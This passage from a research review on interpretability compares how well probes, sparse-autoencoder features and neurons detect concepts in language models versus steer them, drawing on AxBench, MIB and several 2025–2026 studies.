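In the first version of the example, the direction (1, 0) is best for detecting tense, but (1.43, −0.71) is the direction that changes only tense. In more extreme cases, one feature can detect a concept while a different feature controls it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favours. The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every token, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. They then computed two scores.

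To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activated the feature, found the token in each that activated it most, and calculated what fraction of these were among the 20 tokens.

The output score concerns the effect of steering. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then looked at whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

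$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the token's increase in probability.

They applied both scores to 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 features in all. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

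One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Steering it moderately had no recognisable effect, and steering it hard made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Even features with high scores on both can have unexpected effects. When Arad and colleagues steered one that fires on "contact", the model kept writing "lenses".

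The scores don't quite rule out features that both detect and control a concept. A high input score requires a feature to fire on the same tokens that its direction favours. A feature that fires on past-tense verbs but favours the words that typically follow them would get a low input score, even if it detects the past tense reliably. Because language models are trained to predict the next token, features in late layers are likely to favour tokens other than the ones they fire on.

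Comparing meanings depends less on exact tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. Among 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which both descriptions passed their tests, 71 percent had descriptions that differed in meaning. One feature, for example, responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Most of the differing pairs were related, and only 7 percent of the 215 features had no established connection between the two descriptions. The categories are somewhat subjective, though. Two researchers who independently labelled a sample of 40 features agreed on the type of relation 70 percent of the time.

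#### Does choosing output features improve steering?

Arad and colleagues found that steering worked better when they selected features by output score. Without selection, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's favoured tokens. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The method partly guarantees this increase, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 favoured tokens.

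Arad and colleagues ran a more independent test with AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model gives steered answers a score of up to 2 for expressing a concept while staying fluent and on topic. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and discarded features whose output scores fell below various thresholds.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.293 | 0.387 |
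| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench's original SAE result | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is correct relative to AxBench's original results, but much of the gain was present before any selection. Selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with their own result without a minimum. They suggest that their higher score before selection could come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the language model's judgements.

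A bigger problem is that the selected features and the other steering methods are scored on different sets of concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with an SAE feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remain at each threshold, and it takes the other methods' results from AxBench, where they cover the full set. At layer 31, the selected SAE features scored 0.470, while ReFT-r1, a method trained with labels, scored 0.401. At layer 20, the selected features reached 87 percent of ReFT-r1's score. But the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. "Hair", for instance, seems easier to insert into an answer than a concept with no characteristic vocabulary. A fair comparison would score all the methods on the same remaining concepts, or replace each discarded feature with another for the same concept.

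Liu and colleagues retested the output score on 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They compared selection methods that kept the same fraction of pairs, and found no gain from the output score. Judging by their reported percentages, it did about 6 percent worse than no selection, averaged over the fractions kept. Selection based on their descriptions of both ends did 23 percent better than no selection. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier result, because they used a different model, judge, set of instructions and rule for choosing the steering strength. But the benefit of the output score isn't reliable across setups.

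#### Does it explain the side effects?

Neither experiment provides much evidence about entanglement. A feature that made the model write fluently about hair, but also made every story sadder, could still do well on both the output score and AxBench.

Mueller and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in their second steering test, where they chose features by estimated effect on the output. The intended effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly. If the side effects had come from steering features that detect a concept rather than control the output, selectivity should have risen. So the difference between detecting and controlling better explains why steering is sometimes weak than why it has entangled effects.

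The test isn't conclusive, however. It estimates an effect of zero for any feature that never fires on the sentences, even if that feature would control the concept well, so it may have excluded some of the best features for controlling the concept.

### Steering only part of a concept

By itself, splitting a concept across about ten features would only weaken the effect of steering any one of them, so it can't explain the side effects. But it could worsen side effects that have another cause.

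Suppose ten features each raise the past tense by 0.1, and each also changes sentiment by 0.05, up or down at random. To raise the past tense by 1 with a single feature, a researcher has to steer it ten times as hard, which changes sentiment by 0.5. Steering all ten at normal strength also raises the past tense by 1, but the changes in sentiment partly cancel, typically leaving a total change of about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16. Selectivity is roughly three times as high, even though no individual feature is more selective.

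This works only if the side effects differ between the features. If all ten made the text more positive, the total would be 0.5 either way. Researchers could test this by steering the whole group of features for a concept and comparing the group's selectivity with that of the best single feature. Mueller and colleagues steered features in pairs, but the features in each pair stood for different concepts.

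### Pushing activations too far

In the two-number example, selectivity is the same at every steering strength because the intended effect and the side effect grow in proportion. Strength affects selectivity only once steering is strong enough that the later layers stop responding proportionally. In the AxBench runs by Liu and colleagues, the average score fell once the steering factor exceeded 2, and at factors of 3 and above the model mostly repeated tokens. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their maximum, but this factor may not be comparable to those in the AxBench runs because studies multiply different reference values.

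Normalisation is one likely cause of entangled effects. Language models rescale activations at each layer, so a large addition in one direction shrinks the components in other directions. Take the past-tense, positive text with activation (1, 1), and suppose the next layer rescales every activation to its original length. Steering the first feature to 5 gives (5, 1), which is rescaled to (1.39, 0.28). The text is now much less positive, even though the edit didn't change the second number.

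If normalisation were the main cause of the side effects, however, the effects of steering two features together would not be additive. In the example, steering the first feature to 5 raises the first number by 0.39, and steering the second to 5 lowers it by 0.72, so additivity predicts a drop of 0.34. Steering both gives (5, 5), which normalises to (1, 1) again, so the actual change is zero. Mueller and colleagues found almost perfect additivity at strengths up to and including 5, which suggests that normalisation contributed little to the side effects they found.

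Duan varied the strength of edits in GPT-2-small from half to twice the usual amount. The features with the best predictions disturbed fewer later features at the two lower strengths, but their advantage shrank at the highest. This is consistent with predictions from geometry holding for small edits and getting worse as edits grow. It is one small experiment on an old model, so I consider it weak evidence.

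### Links inside the model

The last explanation is that the model has learned a real connection between the concepts. People usually write fairy tales in the past tense, so a model should become more likely to use the past tense when it starts writing one. A fantasy feature that also makes the past tense more likely would then accurately reflect what the model has learned. In the two-number example, the weights 0.5 and 0.6 would represent such connections.

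A featurizer could still achieve perfect selectivity by cancelling the entangled effects. The direction (1.43, −0.71) raises the past-tense tendency while lowering the second number just enough to keep the positive tendency constant. This is useful for changing only the tense, but it hides a real connection from someone who wants to understand the model.

Mueller and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation. The pattern of side effects looked similar whether science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 in the SAE's training data, so it probably doesn't come from that data. But the model can't be the only cause. On Pythia-70M, at a training correlation of 0.1, the Top-K SAE's features had a mean selectivity of 0.84, while the ReLU SAE's had only 0.29. Both SAEs used the same layer of the same model, so links inside the model should have affected them about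 equally.

Changing the text instead of the activation would help separate the two causes. Researchers could rewrite present-tense sentences in the past tense and measure how much the model's tendency to write positively changes. If steering the tense changes that tendency more than rewriting does, the excess would come from the intervention. Generated sentences are well suited to this test because researchers can use the grammar to change one label and keep the others.

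The model's contribution may also vary from text to text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual SAE features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts per feature and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, so any difference in the direction of the effect on the output must come from the later layers.

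Hoang and colleagues studied 10,632 features, from three types of SAE, that a search had linked to the country a city is in. Almost all of them had entangled effects, and only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the type of SAE, another 14 to 36 percent had effects that stayed within a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear structure. Of 239 features that were active when the model copied or looked up words from its prompt, 3 had effects with a consistent direction. Removing nine such features together still cut the model's accuracy on one word-matching task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94 percent on average.

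Hoang and colleagues infer that steering along a single direction may also change related outputs. This is plausible, but they removed features instead of steering them, and they didn't measure effects on labelled concepts. A direction in token scores is also much more specific than a concept. A feature that only put verbs in the past tense would favour "walked" in one sentence and "said" in another. Its effects on token scores would point in different directions even though it never changed another concept, such as sentiment.

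The finding limits the usefulness of a table of average side effects. If the weights 0.5 and 0.6 are only averages over many texts, a correction that cancels a side effect on average could leave it in place in one text and reverse it in another. Duan's measurements agree with the finding for the larger models. On a scale where 1 means that a feature's effects in different texts all lie along the same line, the groups of features he tested averaged 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

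## Does detecting a concept well predict being able to control it?

Doubts about whether detection implies control go back to research on probes. In 2021 Ravichander and colleagues warned that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues tested this the same year with "amnesic probing", in which they removed a property such as part of speech from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy poorly predicted the size of the change. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing discussed the same problem.

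Mueller and colleagues found a related gap for SAE features, but only in generated sentences and two small models. Studies from 2026 cover other models and tasks, and their results conflict much less once we separate two questions: whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one to steer, and whether concepts that are easier to detect are also easier to control.

### The best detector is often a poor steering direction

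A chatbot can receive conflicting instructions from its developer, who writes the system prompt, and its user. For example, the developer might ask for JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied 41 such conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user's instruction. Using activations from before the model wrote its first word, a linear probe could predict which side would win with up to 97 percent balanced accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80 percent, so the activations contained a good deal more information than those two features.

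The researchers then steered the model towards the system prompt in four of the conflicts:

| Direction added at layer 12 | Share of fluent responses that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| The direction that best separated the outcomes | 0.156 |
| Any one of four probes, each trained on one conflict | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| The average of those four probes, same strength | 0.395 |
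| The average of those four probes, best strength | 0.530 |

The average probably works better because it keeps what the four probes share and cancels what is specific to JSON or lists. Even so, two of the eight combinations of conflict and side hardly changed. The steering results also come from a single model.

The best-separating direction did badly for a reason that has to do with how researchers compute it. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each outcome, that direction is

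$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Both numbers also contain random noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two noises is 0.9. Then $\mathbf{w}$ is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second number cancels most of the noise in the first. If the noise is normally distributed, $\mathbf{w}$ classifies 87 percent of texts correctly, compared with 69 percent for the first number alone. But steering along $\mathbf{w}$ lowers the second number almost as much as it raises the first, although the concept doesn't affect the second number. The plain difference in averages, (1, 0), detects the concept less accurately, but steering along it changes only the first number.

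This explanation fits the results of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in averages.

There are exceptions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared steering along a probe's direction with steering along the difference in averages, on sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between sources of knowledge. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's direction raised the success rate only from 41 to 42 percent, while the difference in averages raised it to 60 percent. But in Llama-2-7B, the probe's direction did slightly better on all three tasks.

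Researchers often score SAE features by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples, then steer with the highest-scoring ones. In their main experiment, Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100. Some of the 32 groups they made this way steered better than the top 100 features. If the lower-ranked features all worked about equally well, a few groups would probably do so by luck. The result therefore suggests only that a feature's score is a poor guide to choosing features beyond the top 50.

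### Clear readings without larger effects

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tested whether steering along a fixed direction works better on texts where the probe is more confident. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer on a medical exam question that it gets right in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls this overthinking and tried to correct it by steering. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002.

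None of the 29 ways of adding a fixed direction reliably improved the model's accuracy on the test questions. This steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the runs that Liu examined closely, but the new mistakes cancelled out or outnumbered the corrections.

I wouldn't generalise far from this experiment. The probe separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, when always guessing the more common class would have given 66.7 percent. A stronger probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5 percent, but steering along its direction gained at most 1.5 points, which is well within chance. Correcting a diagnosis is also harder than changing a sentence's tense, because the model has to get a whole chain of reasoning right. Liu got a gain of 2.8 points from a small neural network that adjusted each activation differently, so using one fixed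 direction may be part of the problem.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar lack of connection in Gemma 3 4B. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether the loss is settled or only on paper. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction that separated settled from paper outcomes, including in new prompts. But the size of the difference along this direction between the two prompts in a pair had almost no correlation with the size of the difference in the model's wagers (0.072) or its appetite for risk (0.001).

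Steering didn't help either. On a scale of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, adding the direction raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and subtracting it also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case.

Steering could change the model's wagers only if it changed whether the model treats the outcome as settled, and if the wagers depended on that. It may not have done the first. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether outcomes were settled, steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14 to 20 percent. This check was flawed because some prompts contained the instructions twice, but it leaves open whether a more effective edit would have changed the wagers.

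### Labels that describe only what activates a feature

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Using input and output scores, Arad and colleagues showed that a feature can respond to one thing in the input and promote another in the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a feature's effect can also change with steering strength.

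One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the model by raising the feature's activation while asking the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the answers contained a disclaimer. Steering should have kept that figure high if the feature controlled disclaimers, but the figure fell to 34 percent with moderate steering, when the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and to zero with strong steering. The label described what activated the feature but did not predict the effect of raising it.

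However, only 12 of the 96 answers at the moderate steering strength had varied wording and no repeated phrases, so damage to the model may explain part of the drop in disclaimers.

Lowering a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent and every answer switched to "we", while the text stayed as varied as usual. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen count this as their clearest case of a misleading label. But the drop in disclaimers is what we would expect from the label, so the switch to "we" looks to me more like a large side effect than proof that the label was wrong.

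The researchers then screened the 50 Qwen features most closely linked to the model's introspective style and found no other coherent case. Steering strong enough to change the style usually also ruined the text, so this result doesn't show that such cases are rare.

### A concept that is easy to detect and to control

Output language is a good example of a concept that can be both detected well and controlled. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav found the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, then chose the one that best separated sentences in two languages, without considering its effect on the output.

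Steering along this direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B made 99.4 percent of the characters in the model's answers Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random edit of the same size. Steering the opposite way cut the share to 0.1 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for the random edit. Four larger models from different families also switched completely between English and Chinese at some layer and strength.

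The direction also outperformed the difference in averages when the edits were of equal size in Qwen3.5-2B. It succeeded in 24.5 percent of attempts to switch from English to Chinese, compared with 11.2 percent for the difference in averages, and in 47.5 percent of attempts to switch from Chinese to English, compared with 25.2 percent. So choosing a direction by how well it separates activations isn't always a mistake.

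Language may be an unusually favourable case because it affects nearly every word the model writes, whereas the model could encode that a loss was settled and never use that information. The results also don't mean that the model depends on this one direction. When Srivastav removed it from the early and middle layers of Qwen3.5-2B, the model went on writing Chinese almost as before. Only removing it at the last layer made the model write mostly English.

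### What can researchers measure before they steer?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) is the most direct attempt to forecast control. Its measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens, applied to a layer's activation, ranks the correct next token first (for example, "France" after "Paris is the capital of").

The idea is that the model's final step is roughly linear. If $C$ turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into token scores and $\mathbf{d}$ is the steering direction, then

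$$C(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{d}) \approx C(\mathbf{h}) + C(\mathbf{d})$$

Steering should therefore work if $C(\mathbf{d})$ gives the target token a high score. If most of the correct answers already rank first at a given layer, the model probably represents them there in a form that the final step can use.

Billa tested this on concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia and hot or cold. For each concept, Billa took the highest accessibility at any layer and compared it with the largest increase in the target token's probability from steering. The rank correlations were high, but some of them depended heavily on concepts whose accessibility was close to zero:

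| Model | All 23 or 24 concepts | Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

So in Pythia and Gemma, the measure is better at ruling out unpromising concepts than at ranking the promising ones. The second column is also based on only 9 to 14 concepts per model. An earlier comparison of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers gave a correlation of only 0.18, so Billa built the two-answer concepts to keep those differences from hiding the relationship.

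The test also favours the measure, because both accessibility and success concern the next token. Tense and sentiment affect many possible words, so there may be no single token to look for. An edit at a middle layer can also work through later layers, even if the logit lens can't yet detect the concept at that layer. The SAE features that Mueller and colleagues steered at the middle layer often strongly affected their own concepts.

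#### Probe accuracy and separation

Billa compared trained probes with accessibility as ways to choose a layer for steering. The probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, while steering at the layer with the highest accessibility raised it by 0.350, the most at any layer. An activation with 2,304 numbers gives a probe so many ways to separate two groups that its accuracy hardly distinguishes one layer from another.

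Probe accuracy sometimes predicts how well steering works. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two across layers of speech models. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, but 0.643 for speakers' age in HuBERT. In the HuBERT case, the layer with the highest probe accuracy was next to the layer where steering helped most.

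Separation is more useful for predicting control when researchers measure it along the direction they plan to add. A common measure is the discriminability index $d'$, which divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. In the example with two noisy numbers, $d'$ is 1 along the difference in averages and 2.3 along the best detector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured $d'$ along the difference in averages for 36 datasets. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way when the groups were better separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation correlated with steering success across model families, after controlling for other likely causes.

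These findings are compatible with the results on conflicting instructions. Separation along a fixed kind of direction can help identify which concepts will respond to steering, even though choosing the direction with the most separation can lead to a poor edit.

Overall, measures that account for the path to the output have predicted control better than those that don't. Linear accessibility clearly beat probe accuracy for choosing layers, and its correlations across concepts are high. It is less certain that it would also beat $d'$ along the steering direction. Finding out would require testing both on the same concepts, preferably ones that involve more than a single token.

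#### The geometry of SAE features

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found the lowest steering strength at which each SAE feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They then compared this strength with how closely the feature's direction aligned with its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

Features with closer neighbours generally needed weaker steering. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 to −0.51 in the usable tests on Gemma-2-2B. It was only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero in Qwen3-8B among the features that reached the target. The forecast also depended partly on intervention, because Khan and colleagues had first steered the candidate features and discarded those with little effect on the output.

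The likely mechanism is that steering one feature also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one adds 2 units along the other. This makes refusal easier to induce if the neighbours also promote it. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

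Another option is to begin steering and stop early if it seems to be failing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. It predicts how well steering will work from the first few steps of a steered response, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7 on new concepts. This avoids generating full responses but still requires intervening on the model.

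### Forecasting side effects

Most of these studies steer one concept at a time and measure the effect on that concept, so they can show whether control is possible but reveal little about whether steering leaves other concepts unchanged. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but Duan found that in GPT-2-small, features closely aligned with their neighbours disturbed more features at a later layer. The crowding that makes a feature easy to steer may therefore also make steering it less selective, so a feature predicted to steer strongly could have more side effects.

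Billa measured how much steering disturbed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Concepts with higher accessibility had a larger intended effect for each unit of disturbance, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. But in Gemma-2-2B the disturbance depended almost entirely on the length of the steering vector (correlation 0.96), so their higher ratio of effect to disturbance could come mainly from the larger intended effect. A general change in predictions also doesn't show which concepts changed.

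Srivastav's checks come closer to testing selectivity, because changing the language should not change the content. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made Qwen3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 80.5 percent. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, and accuracy among the valid answers was 92.5 percent. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none gave a valid answer.

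## How do probes, sparse autoencoders and neurons compare under each kind of score?

No study has measured detection, steering strength and selectivity for all the main methods, but two benchmarks together provide many of these measurements. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods detect concepts and how well they steer a model towards them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether methods can change one variable inside a model without changing the others.

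### How AxBench measures detection and steering

Wu and colleagues studied two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts are short descriptions of SAE features from a public list. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer, and the Gemma model wrote 72 answers without it. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. The test texts also include harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

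The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

For the steering score, the Gemma model answers ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues use five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and report the score on the other five.

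Most of the methods find one direction per concept. The detection reading is the dot product of that direction with the activation, and steering adds a multiple of the same direction. The linear probe and the difference in means are familiar from earlier comparisons. Three more methods appear here:

- A supervised steering vector learns to make the model more likely to write the example answers when someone adds it to the activations.
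- ReFT-r1 learns detection and steering together. During training, it adds its direction in proportion to how strongly the text already matches that direction.
- An SAE feature has two directions, one from the encoder for detection and one from the decoder for steering.

Prompting and fine-tuning are included for comparison. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, and for steering, it means instructing the Gemma model to include the concept.

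### How MIB measures selectivity

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues use swaps like those in RAVEL and check whether the model gives the answer expected if only one variable had changed. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a set of features represents the carried digit, copying the features' values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

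One of the five tasks is a version of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities. Half the prompts test the attribute that the swap should change, and half test an attribute that it should leave unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50 percent.

The benchmark compares neurons, SAE features and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). For each, a trained mask selects which features to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own features instead. It rotates the activation onto new axes and adjusts those axes until swapping the values along some of them gives the expected answers.

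### The two benchmarks side by side

The AxBench figures below are averages over the four layers. The selectivity figures are ranges of layer averages across three attributes and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Not measured" means neither benchmark has a figure.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering strength (0 to 2) | Selectivity (RAVEL task, percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | Not measured |
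| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | Not measured | 0.741 | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not measured | 0.615 | Not measured |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | Not measured |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | Not measured |
| SAE feature, matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | Not measured |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | Not measured |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | Not measured |
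| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | Not measured |
| DAS | Not measured | Not measured | 57–75 |
| Mask over neurons | Not measured | Not measured | 53–68 |
| Mask over SAE features | Not measured | Not measured | 49–64 |

Neither AxBench nor MIB gives a complete comparison. AxBench doesn't measure side effects on other concepts, so if a direction put the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer and also made every answer gloomier, its score would not drop because of the gloom. MIB doesn't measure how well a method introduces a concept into open-ended text.

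Other studies fill some of the gaps, but they use different scales. Mueller, Lee and colleagues reported the selectivity of single SAE features, but not of probes or neurons. Huang and colleagues included a kind of probe in the original RAVEL comparison, where it did worse than a version of DAS.

### The same vector detects well and steers badly

AxBench reports both detection and steering scores for nine of its methods, including two unsupervised ones that the table leaves out. The linear probe ranks second on detection and eighth on steering. It uses the same vector for both, so a difference in features can't explain the gap. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.33.

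The difference in means has a detection score that isn't significantly different from the probe's, but its steering score is 2.4 times the probe's. This fits the earlier explanation that a good classifier also uses directions that only share noise with the concept.

SAE features also show this gap between detection and steering. The main SAE result uses the feature whose description gave the concept its name. When Wu and colleagues instead used the feature that best separated the 144 training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

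Small differences near the top of the detection ranking mean little. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a detector can score higher by recognising the writer's style. The case against the probe holds whatever the exact order, because the probe is clearly among the best detectors and its steering score is close to zero.

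Probes can also take SAE features as their input. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared these probes with ordinary ones and found no consistent advantage for the SAE. The sparse probes of Mueller, Lee and colleagues didn't beat ordinary ones either.

### Do SAE features beat neurons under intervention?

In MIB, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested masks over both neurons and SAE features for 16 combinations of task, model and variable. When scores are averaged over layers, neurons scored higher in all 16, by 1 to 14 points and by 7 on average. At each method's best layer, neurons scored higher in 13 combinations and one point lower in the other three.

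On the RAVEL task, the mask over SAE features scored 49 to 64 percent, where doing nothing would score about 50. Yet an SAE should make a concept easier to isolate than neurons do, since the neurons here are single coordinates of a layer's output.

Part of the shortfall may come from choosing the features rather than from the features themselves. An SAE has far more features than the activation has coordinates, so a mask over them has more ways to fit the training examples by accident. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list the amount of training data for each task, which allows a rough check:

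| Task | Training examples | Average lead of neurons over SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about colours | 110 | 9 points |
| School science questions | 2,251 | 12 points |
| Two-digit addition | 34,400 | 5 points |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 3 points |

The lead is smaller on the two tasks with the most data. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Training the masks on different amounts of data for a single task would help show whether the amount of data affects the lead.

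*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) found a similar result earlier, on a smaller scale. Using 40 cities that the model knew, Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change the model's answer for a city's country without changing its answer for the continent, and the reverse. At layer 1, neurons scored 71 and 72 percent on the two tasks. The best of four published SAEs scored 73 on both, the other three scored between 43 and 59, and DAS scored 94 and 96.

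The neurons' scores overstate their performance. When Chaudhary and Geiger targeted the country, the trained mask swapped 89 percent of the neurons. The model then gave the new country 96 percent of the time but kept the old continent only 46 percent of the time. Some of those 46 percent must be pairs of cities on the same continent, for which the expected answer is the same whatever the edit does. The mask replaced most of the model's information about the city and did very little to separate the country from the continent.

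Some of the SAEs' low scores come instead from poor reconstruction. Even before any swap, one SAE's reconstructions preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of the cities. An intervention on such an SAE can fail even if its features separate countries from continents perfectly.

The original RAVEL comparison is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues chose features in two ways. For SAEs and principal components, they trained a classifier to predict the attribute and kept the features with large weights. For neurons and DAS, they trained directly on the swaps. The best method was multi-task DAS, which trains on examples where the answer should change and examples where it should stay the same. We can't tell how much of its lead came from better directions and how much from choosing them by their effects. MIB is more informative because it trains the same kind of mask for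 neurons and SAE features.

#### A case where sparse features helped

The results in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* favour SAEs. The main task is to steer a model towards short, safe or long paths through a grid with walls. A program can check every path, so the results don't depend on a probe or a judge. The method edits query activations, which determine what information each token takes from the earlier text. It moves either the SAE features or the raw activations step by step towards their average for the target kind of path.

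Across three models and three targets, the sparse version succeeded more often in all nine comparisons, but by at most 1.5 points. With about 3,000 test grids, chance could explain any one of those differences. The sparse version also produced fewer invalid paths in all nine, by 0.5 to 6.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the larger of these gaps.

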